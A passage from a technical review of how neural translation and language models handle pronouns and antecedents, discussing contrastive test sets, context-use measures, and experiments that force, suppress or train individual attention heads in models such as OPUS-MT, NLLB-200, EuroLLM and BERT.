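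A recurrent model based on Bawden and colleagues' best design, which does produce the previous German sentence, got 58% of the same examples right, while a recurrent model without context got 38%. Three more recent pretrained models, which Mąka and colleagues fine-tuned to read the previous and current sentences as one text, scored higher, with 78% or 79% on all of ContraPro. The one they also tested on the French set scored 92% there.

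A correct ranking shows only that the model assigns the right pronoun a higher probability than the wrong ones in an otherwise fixed sentence. When it translates freely, it may write a completely different sentence. It also relies on its own translation of the previous sentence, whereas the test supplies a correct one. If the model had translated the animal as a baseball bat, *Schläger*, which is masculine, *er* would be the consistent pronoun. In *Document-Level Language Models for Machine Translation* (2023), two systems had similar contrastive scores on news texts but very different scores when they translated freely.

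### The words that translators rely on

In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin, Fernandes and colleagues asked 20 professional translators to choose between two French versions of an English sentence and highlight the words that helped them decide. The pronoun examples came from the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset. Translators chose correctly 78.4% of the time without context, 90.6% with the previous English sentence, 93.0% with the previous French one, and 95.9% with five previous sentences in both languages.

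Translators highlighted the antecedent most often, and about three quarters of these antecedents were French. This makes sense, because only the French noun shows its gender. However, translators often highlighted different words from one another. The average overlap between two translators was an F1 of 0.52, where 1 means identical choices.

Yin and colleagues then trained a transformer that reads the five previous sentences in both languages together with the current one. On 1,000 examples, they measured how much attention the pronoun gave to the highlighted words. They also ranked all the words by attention and noted the position of the first highlighted one. For each kind of attention, these are the best scores that any head achieved:

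| Kind of attention | Weight on highlighted words | Position of first highlighted word |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 8.5 |
| Cross-attention | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 13.5 |
| Evenly spread attention | 0.04 | 12.6 |

One encoder head matches the highlighted words strongly, putting 61% of its weight on them. But no encoder head has an average position better than 8.5, so this head must give them little weight in some examples. Decoder self-attention, the only kind that connects French words with each other, matches the translators' choices poorly, even though the translators relied mainly on French words. Yin and colleagues suggest that the task may explain part of this difference, because the translators were choosing between finished translations and might look at the English more when writing their own.

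### Training attention towards those words

Yin and colleagues also used the highlighted words to train attention directly. They added a penalty that grows when the model gives these words too little weight, and applied it to about 11,500 examples. They trained one model with the penalty from the start and another with it only after the model had learned to translate. In the second model, the best cross-attention head's weight on highlighted words rose from 0.13 to 0.63.

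The first two rows of the table measure free translation. The others give the percentage of correct rankings, and "masked" means that the experimenters hid the words from the model:

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty from the start | Penalty added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| Pronoun F-measure | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset | 90.0 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
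| Bawden and colleagues' pronoun test | 60.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| Highlighted examples, full context | 82.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Highlighted words masked | 75.1 | 69.4 | 55.0 |
| Random 10% of context masked | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| All context masked | 65.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

The F-measure compares the pronouns in a translation the model generates with those in a human translation. It rose by a third in the model with the later penalty, while the score on the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset hardly changed. A contrastive test can therefore miss an improvement in actual translation. The penalty may not account for the whole improvement, because one training batch in five came from the translators' pronoun examples. Training a model on the same examples without the penalty would show how much the extra training on them contributed.

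The masking results give the most direct evidence of whether the models need the words they attend to. Masking the highlighted words lowers the accuracy of the model without the penalty by 7.4 points, while masking random words lowers it by 6.5. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary models don't use the relevant context.

That conclusion seems too strong. Evenly spread attention gives the highlighted words a weight of 0.04, so they make up roughly 4% of the text, and random masking hides more than twice as many words. Masking the whole context lowers the score by 17.2 points, so the few highlighted words account for over 40% of the context's contribution. The ordinary model uses them, but far less than the model with the later penalty, which loses 31.7 points without them and ends up close to guessing.

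### Context or training noise

Li and colleagues argue that a separate context encoder acts mainly as a source of noise, which would make it useful during training but unnecessary afterwards. When they trained a model with real context and then switched the encoder off, BLEU rose slightly, from 30.7 to 31.1.

They also replaced the context encoder with noise, by adding random numbers to the output of the ordinary encoder. On English-German, this raised BLEU from 30.2 to 30.9, while real context raised it to 30.7. Using both gave 30.9. In a separate Chinese-English experiment, the benefit of noise shrank as the training data grew from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs, as one would expect if noise works by reducing overfitting.

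This is good evidence about the source of the BLEU gains, but overall BLEU is a poor measure of pronoun translation. Voita and colleagues' model did lose BLEU when they shuffled its context, and the 20-point gain on ContraPro for antecedents in the previous sentence is hard to explain as an effect of noise. Noise might make a model more accurate in general, but it carries no information about whether "it" refers to a bat or a tree.

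### Measuring reliance on context

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the use of context depends on the model's design. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, trained two kinds of model on the same TED talks. One reads up to five previous sentences and the current one as a single text, and the other has separate encoders for the context. Their English-German results were:

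| Measure | Single text | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no context | 23.4 | 23.7 |
| BLEU, correct context | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| BLEU, random tokens as context | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| ContraPro accuracy, no context (%) | 45 | 43 |
| ContraPro accuracy, five sentences (%) | 58 | 43 |

The model with separate encoders translates equally well whatever the context is, which agrees with Li and colleagues. Mohammed and Niculae point out that a design with a gate, such as Voita and colleagues', might do better. The single-text model loses 3 BLEU points when given random tokens as context, and they take this to mean that it uses the correct context. But the correct context gives no higher BLEU than no context, so the loss may only show that random tokens disrupt the model. The 13-point gain on ContraPro is much better evidence that the model uses context.

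Mohammed and Niculae also estimated how much each input word contributes to the translated pronoun. They used ALTI+, which follows these contributions through all the layers instead of reading one head's weights. In the single-text model, the context as a whole contributed 78% and the antecedent 2.9%. In the model with separate encoders, the figures were 2.4% and 0.07%.

The antecedent's 3.7% share of the context's contribution in the single-text model is hard to interpret without a comparison. ContraPro sentences average about 8.5 words, so five sentences in each language total about 85 words. If every word contributed equally, an antecedent of one word in each language would get 2.4%, and one of two words in each would get 4.7%. Comparing the antecedent with other nouns in the same context would show whether its share is unusually large.

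A high share doesn't guarantee good use of context either. Mohammed and Niculae gave five previous sentences to an English-French model trained only on single sentences. The antecedent contributed 3.6%, more than the 2.6% in the single-text model, but the translations were very poor, with a BLEU of 9.4 instead of 35.6.

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method that starts from the translation. It first looks for words whose probabilities change when the context is removed. If *p* gives the probabilities of each possible next word with context and *q* those without, the most reliable measure of change in their tests was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

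$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Suppose context changes the probability of *sie* from 0.1 to 0.7, of *es* from 0.7 to 0.2, and of *er* from 0.2 to 0.1. The divergence is 1.04, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the context did not change these probabilities. The second step traces a large change back to particular context words, for example with gradients, which measure how sensitive the result is to each word.

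The researchers also checked how many correct pronouns needed the context. Their most accurate English-French model, translating freely, got 83% of 250 examples from Yin and colleagues' collection right. It needed context for 58% and didn't need it for the other 25%. On Bawden and colleagues' pronoun examples, it got 68% right but needed context for only 31%. Sarti and colleagues explain that a model can often be right by default, for instance by choosing the masculine. Pronoun accuracy alone therefore overstates how much a model uses context.

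They tried attention weights for the second step as well, using the head that best matched the human annotations in each dataset. When the first step had to find the context-dependent words automatically, this head's score fell more than those of the other methods. They note that in practice nobody would know in advance which head to choose.

One of their examples shows a model relying on the wrong part of the context. A mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and the next sentence says that "they" travelled in a carriage. Without context, the model correctly wrote *ils*, the form for a mixed group. With context, it incorrectly wrote the feminine *elles*, and the method traced this choice to the market women.

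### Large language models

These experiments used dedicated translation models, so their results may not carry over to large language models used for translation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models use context better when they reason step by step before translating. A model might write in its reasoning that "it" refers to the bat, but this wouldn't prove that the bat determined the translated pronoun.

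Sarti and colleagues' method also works with this type of model and could test the connection. A simpler test would replace the bat with a masculine noun and check whether *sie* changes to *er*. The replacement would have to fit the rest of the text equally well, so that gender is the only relevant difference.

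## Changing individual heads in translation models

Hiding or replacing the context shows whether a translation model uses it, but not which heads carry the information. Mąka and colleagues tested heads one at a time by fixing how much attention each gave to the antecedent while the model was choosing a pronoun. One decoder head had a large effect on that choice.

### Two models and five relations

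The experiments used two public translation models, OPUS-MT and NLLB-200. OPUS-MT translates English into German. Its encoder and decoder each have six layers, with eight heads per layer for each type of attention. NLLB-200 is multilingual, and the version used has about 600 million parameters. Its encoder and decoder each have 12 layers, with 16 heads per layer for each type. Counting encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention, OPUS-MT has 144 heads and NLLB-200 has 576.

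Both models had learned to translate single sentences. Mąka and colleagues fine-tuned them on TED talks to use previous sentences as well, in both languages, with a separator token between sentences. Before any heads were changed, the models chose the correct pronoun this often:

| Model | Context sentences | Test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1 | ContraPro (German) | 78.35 |
| OPUS-MT | 3 | ContraPro (German) | 79.08 |
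| NLLB-200 | 1 | ContraPro (German) | 77.95 |
| NLLB-200 | 1 | Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (French) | 91.89 |

OPUS-MT without the context training scored 81.46% on the ContraPro examples in which the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun.

For each head, they looked at up to two of five relations between words. The bat example illustrates all five. The English is "The bat left the tree. It was hungry." and the German is "Die Fledermaus verließ den Baum. Sie war hungrig." *S* stands for the source text, *T* for the translation, *P* for the pronoun and *C* for the context word that settles it, here the antecedent:

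| Relation | Kind of attention | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_P \to S_C$ | encoder | "It" | "bat" |
| $T_P \to S_P$ | cross | the step that predicts *Sie* | "It" |
| $T_P \to S_C$ | cross | the step that predicts *Sie* | "bat" |
| $T_P \to T_C$ | decoder | the step that predicts *Sie* | the step that predicts *Fledermaus* |
| $T_P \to T_{C+1}$ | decoder | the step that predicts *Sie* | the step that reads *Fledermaus* |

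*Fledermaus* appears twice because a decoder reads the last word of the translation so far and predicts the next one. At one step it reads *Die* and predicts *Fledermaus*, and at the next it reads *Fledermaus* and predicts *verließ*. A later head can attend to either step, and both can contain information about the noun's gender. At the earlier step, this information can come from *Die* alone, which is a feminine article here, so attention to that step doesn't prove that the head uses the noun.

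### Average attention and correlation with correct answers

Two of the three measurements leave the model unchanged. The simpler of these two is a head's attention weight for a relation, averaged over all the test examples.

The other compares examples with each other. If a head helps the model find the antecedent, its weight there should be larger when the model gets the pronoun right. Mąka and colleagues measured this with the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for cases where one variable is either 0 or 1:

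$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the head's mean weights in the examples the model gets right and wrong, *s* is the standard deviation of the weights, and *p* is the model's accuracy. At 78% accuracy, a correlation of 0.3 means the head's mean weight is about 0.7 standard deviations higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

A correlation like this can arise without the head doing anything useful. For example, a nearby antecedent might attract more attention and also be easier for the rest of the model to use. Conversely, some heads had low correlations, but altering them changed accuracy considerably.

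### Forcing a head's attention to a chosen value

In the third measurement, the experimenters intervene at the step where the model predicts the pronoun. They set a head's total weight on the antecedent to a chosen value *C*, such as 0.99, and leave the raw scores of all other tokens unchanged.

The new raw score follows from the softmax formula. Let the antecedent have *n* tokens, each of which gets the same new score $\tilde{s}$, and let *R* be the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. The antecedent's total weight must equal *C*:

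$$\frac{n\,e^{\tilde{s}}}{n\,e^{\tilde{s}} + R} = C$$

Multiplying out gives $n\,e^{\tilde{s}}(1-C) = C\,R$, and therefore:

$$\tilde{s} = \ln\left(\frac{C\,R}{n\,(1-C)}\right)$$

Suppose that *Fledermaus* is one token with an exponential of 1, and that the only other tokens are *Baum* with 3 and *verließ* with 1, so that *R* = 4. To give *Fledermaus* a weight of 0.99, its exponential must be 0.99 × 4 / 0.01 = 396, which is a raw score of 5.98. For a weight of 0.01, it must be 0.01 × 4 / 0.99 = 0.0404, a raw score of −3.21. The weights are then:

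| | *Fledermaus* | *Baum* | *verließ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| *C* = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| *C* = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7425 | 0.2475 |

*Baum* always gets three times the weight of *verließ*, because the intervention doesn't change their scores. If *Fledermaus* were split into two tokens, each would get half the chosen weight.

Mąka and colleagues tried five values of *C* on the OPUS-MT models. Accuracy mostly rose or fell steadily between the extremes, so they used only 0.01 and 0.99 on NLLB-200. They interpret a drop in accuracy at 0.01 as a sign that the model was using the head's attention to the antecedent, and a gain at 0.99 as a sign that more of this attention would help. They disregard drops at 0.99 because forcing a head to attend to one word may disrupt another useful function.

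Suppression has a similar side effect. In the example, most of the weight that *Fledermaus* loses goes to *Baum*, a masculine noun, so the head might now supply the wrong gender rather than no gender. This is less of a concern because the experimenters also disabled each head by spreading its attention evenly over all tokens, and the results matched those for suppression.

### Head d-6-4 in OPUS-MT

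Each head's label gives the kind of attention (*e* for encoder, *c* for cross and *d* for decoder), then the layer and the head, both counted from 1. The head with the largest effect in OPUS-MT is d-6-4, in the last decoder layer. It attends to the step that predicts the antecedent. Suppressing this attention lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and strengthening it raises accuracy by more than 5. The weight of this attention also has the highest correlation with correct answers, above 0.3 in all three versions of the model.

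These effects are much too large to be due to chance on a test of 12,000 examples, even allowing for the number of heads and relations tested. They establish that a particular head's attention to the antecedent changes which pronoun the model prefers. The attention weights of head 5-4 in BERT and the averaged weights in Voita and colleagues' model could not establish this.

The same head already did this in the version of OPUS-MT trained only on single sentences. It had presumably learned to find antecedents within a sentence, and the context training extended this to earlier sentences.

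The 10-point loss also indicates that OPUS-MT needs d-6-4 for a substantial minority of pronouns, but not for most. With the head suppressed, the model would still be right about two thirds of the time, compared with 47% for Müller and colleagues' transformer without context. Part of the remaining accuracy comes from defaults such as *es*, but other heads probably supply some of it.

Other heads in OPUS-MT matter less:

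- e-6-1 is the only encoder head that attends strongly from "It" to "bat". Suppressing it lowers accuracy in all three versions, but by less than suppressing d-6-4. Strengthening it helps only the version with three context sentences, by 1.6 points.
- Six cross-attention heads attend prominently from the predicted pronoun to "It", but only c-5-1 and, to a lesser extent, c-5-2 respond to changes.
- No cross-attention head attends strongly from the predicted pronoun to "bat", though forcing c-5-8 to do so improves accuracy.

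The response of c-5-1 suggests that the encoder adds information about the bat to the vector for "It", because the English word alone doesn't indicate whether to use *er*, *sie* or *es*. No single encoder head has a large effect, so several of them may contribute this information.

Mąka and colleagues suggest that the important decoder heads are in high layers because a head can look for the antecedent only after the model has roughly determined what kind of word comes next.

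### Heads that attend without effect

In NLLB-200, e-12-4 is the only encoder head that attends strongly from the English pronoun to its antecedent when the model translates into German. By the standards used for BERT, it looks like a coreference head, but neither suppressing nor strengthening this attention affects accuracy. For French, e-12-4 and at least three other encoder heads attend to the antecedent, and changing this attention in any one of them doesn't affect accuracy either.

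The French score of 92% leaves little room for improvement, which could explain why strengthening these heads doesn't help, but not why suppressing them does no harm.

Mąka and colleagues divide the heads into six groups according to whether they attend to a relation and how accuracy responds. A head can belong to different groups for different relations:

| Attends? | Suppressed to 0.01 | Forced to 0.99 | Example |
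|---|---|---|---|
| yes | accuracy falls | accuracy rises | d-6-4 in OPUS-MT |
| yes | accuracy falls | no gain | d-9-9 in NLLB-200 (German) |
| yes | no change | accuracy rises | c-8-9 in NLLB-200 (German), weakly |
| yes | no change | no change | e-12-4 in NLLB-200 |
| no | no change | accuracy rises | d-10-6 in NLLB-200 |
| no | no change | no change | most heads |

They interpret heads that help when attending but gain nothing from attending more as already doing this job as well as possible. When only strengthening a head has an effect, they suppose that it misses some antecedents and that other heads cover the examples it gets right. They suggest that heads that respond to neither change serve some purpose other than choosing pronouns. The table has no row for heads that don't attend but whose suppression hurts performance, because a weight already close to 0.01 can't fall much further.

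Head d-10-6 normally gives the German antecedent little attention, but forcing it to attend there raises accuracy by about 3 points. The head can therefore copy information that helps the model choose the pronoun when its attention is directed to the right word, but this doesn't mean that it tracks antecedents itself.

An attention head's role can vary with the target language. Head d-9-9 in NLLB-200 attends to the antecedent in both German and French. When the model translates into German, the head's weight correlates with correct answers more strongly than any other head's, and suppressing it lowers accuracy, but changing it makes no difference in French.

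### Strengthening two heads at once

If two heads provide the same information, strengthening both should help little more than strengthening one. Mąka and colleagues tested this by forcing pairs of heads to 0.99 and calculating how much of the expected gain was missing. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gains from each head alone and $g_{12}$ is the gain from both together, the overlap is:

$$O = \frac{g_1 + g_2 - g_{12}}{g_1 + g_2}$$

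For example, if two heads add 3 points each separately but 5 points together, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%. All the measured overlaps were below 30%. Most were below 20% for German, and they ranged from 15% to 26% for French. Mąka and colleagues conclude that the heads largely complement each other.

These percentages understate how much the heads duplicate each other. Two heads with equal gains that duplicate each other completely have an overlap of only 50%. If the gains are 5 and 2 points and the weaker head adds nothing to the stronger one, the overlap is 29%. An overlap of 26% could therefore mean that one head is almost entirely redundant. The typical German figures are low enough to support the conclusion for heads with similar gains.

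The test also only strengthens heads, so it doesn't show whether one head can replace another that has been suppressed, and therefore whether a model needs a particular head. Suppressing pairs of heads to 0.01 would test that, and could also show whether e-12-4 has no effect because other heads do the same thing.

### Training a head to find the antecedent

Forcing a head to give the antecedent an attention weight of 0.99 relies on the test's annotations, so the head doesn't have to find the antecedent itself. The gain shows how useful that information would be at a particular point in the network.

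To see whether a head could learn to, Mąka and colleagues trained four heads of OPUS-MT separately on 8,347 pronoun examples from the TED talks. They changed only the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys, so the head could learn where to look but not what to copy. The training target was the set of raw scores that an unchanged copy of the model would have if they forced the same head to 0.99. These are the gains on ContraPro, in percentage points:

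| Head | Relation | Same sentence: forced | trained | One context sentence: forced | trained | Three context sentences: forced | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-6-4 | $T_P \to T_C$ | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| d-6-6 | $T_P \to T_C$ | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| d-6-7 | $T_P \to T_{C+1}$ | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| c-5-1 | $T_P \to S_P$ | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

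The largest gain from training is 5 points, for the model without context on examples whose antecedent is in the same sentence. The context-aware models gain at most 3.7 and 3.0 points.

Forcing d-6-4 helps more with three context sentences than with one, partly because the context more often includes the antecedent. The antecedent is more than one sentence back in 21% of ContraPro examples, so the version with one context sentence doesn't have it in its input. It is more than three sentences back in only 4%.

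Training shows the opposite pattern. Within a sentence, training d-6-4 achieves almost 90% of the gain from forcing, but with three context sentences it achieves only about 40%. Mąka and colleagues point out that only 845 training examples have an antecedent two sentences back, and only 355 have one three sentences back. They also suggest that the vectors reaching the head may not contain enough information to identify the antecedent.

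The results for c-5-1 fit either explanation. This head only has to find the English pronoun in the current sentence, which is much easier. Training recovers more than 80% of its forced gain in every version. The hard part for d-6-4 seems to be finding the right noun among several sentences.

This experiment isolates the effect of attention better than Yin and colleagues' attempt to train attention, in which the model was also trained to translate the pronoun examples. Here the training never rewards a correct translation, so the gains must come from where the head attends. The improvement also carries over to a different kind of text, since the training uses talks and the test uses film subtitles.

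With one context sentence, training d-6-4 hardly changed overall translation quality, moving BLEU on TED talks from 34.40 to 34.50. This suggests the method can be used without harming overall quality, but BLEU is not a sensitive test of individual heads. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian model lowered BLEU by only 0.15, with specialised heads pruned last. A head could therefore be important for pronouns even if removing it barely changed BLEU.

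### Correct German context and ready-made translations

In all these experiments, the test supplied a correct German translation of the previous sentence, so *Fledermaus* was always there for d-6-4 to attend to. The head's effect could differ when the model uses its own translation.

It wouldn't necessarily be smaller, because only decoder self-attention connects the pronoun directly with the noun that the model has chosen.

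In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) studied training data rather than individual heads, but they used the more realistic setup, in which models produce their own translation of the context. Adding more English-German examples with ambiguous pronouns raised one language model's accuracy on such pronouns from 63.6% to 71.2%, while its scores on other kinds of context-dependent wording changed by a point or less. Forcing and training heads in this setup would show how much of d-6-4's effect remains.

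The tests are also contrastive, so a gain of 5 points may not mean that the model produces more correct pronouns in its own translations. When OPUS-MT with one context sentence translated the ContraPro sentences freely, training d-6-4 raised BLEU from 31.00 to 31.17, which is too small a change to show whether the pronouns improved. Counting the correct pronouns in those translations would be more useful.

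Two language pairs are also a narrow basis for general conclusions, especially since German and French both mark noun gender on articles. A language without articles, such as Russian, would give the decoder fewer clues to a noun's gender.

### The same test on language models

Forcing is slow because each head and relation needs its own run through the test set. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, estimated that a complete search of EuroLLM 9B, a language model with 1,344 heads, would take 5,824 hours on one graphics processor. The search covers ten relations instead of five because this kind of model also reads the source text one word at a time, which gives each source word two positions.

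Their shortcut starts from a loss that measures how far the model prefers a wrong word to the correct one:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \max_i P(w_i) - P(c)\right)$$

If the model gives the correct pronoun, *sie*, a probability of 0.30 and gives *es* 0.45, the loss is 0.15. If *sie* is the most probable, the loss is 0. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly more attention to the antecedent in a given head would reduce the loss. The researchers forced only the 3% of head-relation pairs with the most promising gradients, which cut the time for EuroLLM 9B to 175 hours.

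This method is good at finding heads that would help if they attended more, but less suited to finding heads that a model already depends on, since a larger weight on those heads may not help further.

The follow-up covered four language models, translation into German, French, Polish and Russian, and several problems besides pronouns, such as formal and informal "you". It again found heads that attend strongly without affecting accuracy. In the smaller EuroLLM 1.7B, head 14-9 attends strongly from the German pronoun to "it", but accuracy stayed within the margin of error at every tested value of *C* from 0.01 to 0.99. Maka and colleagues now suggest that such heads are redundant and that others, such as 15-9, can do the same job. Their earlier paper suggested that unresponsive heads were important for other tasks. Suppressing 14-9 and 15-9 together would help decide between the two explanations.

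Some heads improved accuracy on different problems in different languages. For instance, forcing head 18-6 to attend to various useful words helped with more than pronouns. The head seems to pass on information that is useful for several choices, including the choice of pronoun, so calling it a pronoun head would be misleading.

Training individual heads also improved EuroLLM 1.7B, which started at 83.14% on ContraPro with one context sentence. Training head 19-4 added 2.7 points, almost as much as forcing it, but training head 21-15 added only 1.0 of a possible 3.6 points. The training examples came from the same subtitle collection as ContraPro, so these gains are weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier result with TED talks.

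### Removing several heads together

If several heads carry the same information, removing them as a group should have a larger effect than removing any one. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, tried this on three language models trained for translation. In their sentences, the pronoun shows the gender of a noun, which reverses the usual problem. For example, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper because "she" or "he" helped clean, and the model has to translate "housekeeper" with a feminine or masculine form.

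They ranked the heads by their attention to "he" or "she" at the point where the model writes the profession, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. They used only sentence pairs in which the model had originally got both versions right. For Italian, the article switched to the wrong gender this often:

| Model | Heads removed | Feminine to masculine (%) | Masculine to feminine (%) |
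|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3 | 9.5 |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

Results were similar for French and Spanish. Removing up to 20 random heads changed little, but most heads probably have little effect on anything. Removing heads that attend strongly to some other word in the sentence would be a stricter control.

The difference between the genders probably reflects a masculine default. When the pronoun was "they", the three models chose masculine forms in 76% to 89% of the Italian sentences. A model that fails to track "he" will therefore usually still choose the right form, and a head that carries both genders equally well could seem to matter only for feminine forms. The same problem could affect ContraPro, where *es* is the default guess and an overall score doesn't show which pronouns a head affects.

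The defaults also give a rough idea of how much information the remaining heads supply. Without a "he" or "she", TowerInstruct used masculine forms 76% of the time. With the pronoun present but four heads removed, 74% of its feminine forms became masculine, so removing those heads was almost as damaging as removing the pronoun. TowerPlus has a stronger masculine default, 89%, but only 27% of its feminine forms changed when heads were removed. The two percentages for each model come from different sets of sentences, but the gap for TowerPlus is large enough to suggest that information about the pronoun still arrives by other routes. Manna and colleagues caution that their method misses indirect routes, in which one head passes the pronoun's gender to another word and a later head retrieves it from that word.

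## Altering attention in BERT and later language models

No study appears to have removed head 5-4, or any other coreference head in BERT, and then measured how well BERT handles coreference. The head's 65% accuracy can't measure the effect of removing it, because that figure is computed from the head's own attention weights. BERT predicts hidden words rather than links between mentions, so an experimenter has to look for signs of coreference in those predictions, for example by hiding a reflexive and checking which form BERT predicts.

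Two papers on BART use similar methods for a different purpose. *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* replaced the weights of BART's most coreference-like head with a matrix of known coreference links, in the hope of producing better summaries. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) switched off heads that carried such added links. ROUGE scores, which measure how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, fell by 1.6% to 4.9%. Because the researchers had put the links into these heads themselves, the drop doesn't show whether a model relies on heads that learned to find antecedents in ordinary training.

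### Flattening one layer of BERT at a time

The closest evidence on BERT itself comes from *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019), which used BERT's vectors to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Making attention uniform in the lower layers of BERT-base improved those layers' predictions for short stretches of text. The researchers then tested whether the same change also improved BERT's handling of grammar.

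To flatten a layer, they filled the query and key matrices of all 12 heads with zeros. All the raw scores are then equal, so softmax gives each of the *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n*. They also replaced the value matrices with identity matrices, which pass on the previous layer's vectors unchanged. The heads then give every token the same average of all the input vectors. Each token keeps its own vector, because the layer adds the heads' output to it, but the layer can no longer pass information selectively from one word to another.

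In the reflexive tests, BERT chooses between a singular and a plural form. In the invented sentence "The pilot that the guards admire hurt ___", it should prefer "himself" to "themselves", although "guards" is nearer. Guessing would score 50%. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Position of the reflexive | Sentences | Unaltered | Layer 1 flat | Layer 2 flat | Layer 3 flat | Layer 4 flat | Layer 5 flat | Layer 6 flat |
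|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 280 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Inside a clause such as "the guards said that …" | 3,360 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Across a relative clause | 22,400 | 80 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 68 | 66 | 79 |

Flattening layer 5 raises accuracy in simple sentences from 94% to 100% but lowers it across a relative clause from 80% to 66%, a drop that removes almost half of BERT's lead over guessing. Toneva and Wehbe emphasise the improvements from flattening lower layers and describe the results for layers 3 to 5 as similar to those for layers 1, 2 and 6. But for reflexives across a relative clause, the results for layers 4 and 5 differ from those for layers 1, 2 and 6.

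This may be because a simple sentence has only one noun, so an average over all its words still indicates whether that noun is singular. A relative clause adds a second noun, and the average mixes the two. But this doesn't explain why flattening layers 3 and 6 does no comparable harm. Layers 4 and 5 evidently contribute something to sentences with a second noun that the other layers don't fully replace.

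Whatever they contribute is not specific to anaphors. Flattening layer 5 also lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement, from 89% to 83% when an object relative clause separated the verb from its subject, and from 86% to 75% when that clause lacked the word "that". BERT may simply have become worse at matching verbs with their subjects, which reflexives also require because a reflexive's antecedent is the subject of its verb.

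It is unclear whether head 5-4 is even in the layer whose flattening caused the 14-point loss. Toneva and Wehbe count layers from 1. If the label 5-4 also counts from 1, the head is in that layer. If the label counts from 0, the head is in their layer 6, whose flattening lowers the score by 1 point. Toneva and Wehbe also don't say whether they used the cased or the uncased BERT-base, which are separately trained networks.

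The change also affected all 12 heads in the layer at once, replacing both what they copy and where they attend, so the loss could come from any of them. In unaltered BERT, attention from reflexives hardly favours the antecedent when averaged over a layer's heads. If layer 5 does link reflexives to subjects, one or two heads may be mostly responsible, or the information may pass through the verb. Flattening the heads one at a time, with their value matrices intact, would distinguish these possibilities.

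### Swapping activations between Winograd sentences

Flattening destroys information, but a gentler intervention replaces part of a network's computation with the corresponding part from a similar sentence, so the heads still receive realistic values. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, using Winograd pairs such as "Paul tried to call George but ___ wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". The blank refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second.

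They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two names in its place. Then they ran the first sentence again with one vector taken from the second. If Paul was four times as probable as George before the swap and half as probable after it, the effect is 4 / 0.5 = 8. An effect of 1 means the swap didn't change the ratio. To check whether changing any word would produce the effect seen in Winograd pairs, they also swapped vectors between sentences ending in synonyms, such as "available" and "accessible", and found no significant effect.

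BERT was a poor subject for this experiment. The uncased BERT-base model preferred the correct name in both sentences for only 22 of the 200 pairs. Its preference moved in the right direction in 59.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. BERT therefore had little success on these sentences that head 5-4 could explain, whatever the head does in ordinary text.

Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore concentrated on the largest version of ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. It got both sentences right in 31.5% of pairs, and its predictions shifted in the right direction in 81.5%. In the early layers, swapping the vector of the final cue word was enough to switch the prediction, but this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the hidden pronoun affected the prediction from layer 6, swaps at various other words from layer 7, and swaps at the two names from layer 9. Information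 from the cue word seems to spread through the sentence before it reaches the names.

Swaps at separators and final full stops had no systematic effect, even though these tokens attract much of the attention in late layers. This supports leaving them out when scoring heads, at least for ALBERT.

Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped queries, keys and values separately and traced the effect to a relatively small set of heads, which pass on the information that determines which name the pronoun attends to. This is better evidence about pronoun heads than flattening a layer provides, but it can't be assumed to hold for BERT-base, because the largest RoBERTa gave layer-by-layer results similar to ALBERT's while the smaller models didn't.

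### Heads that carry gender associations

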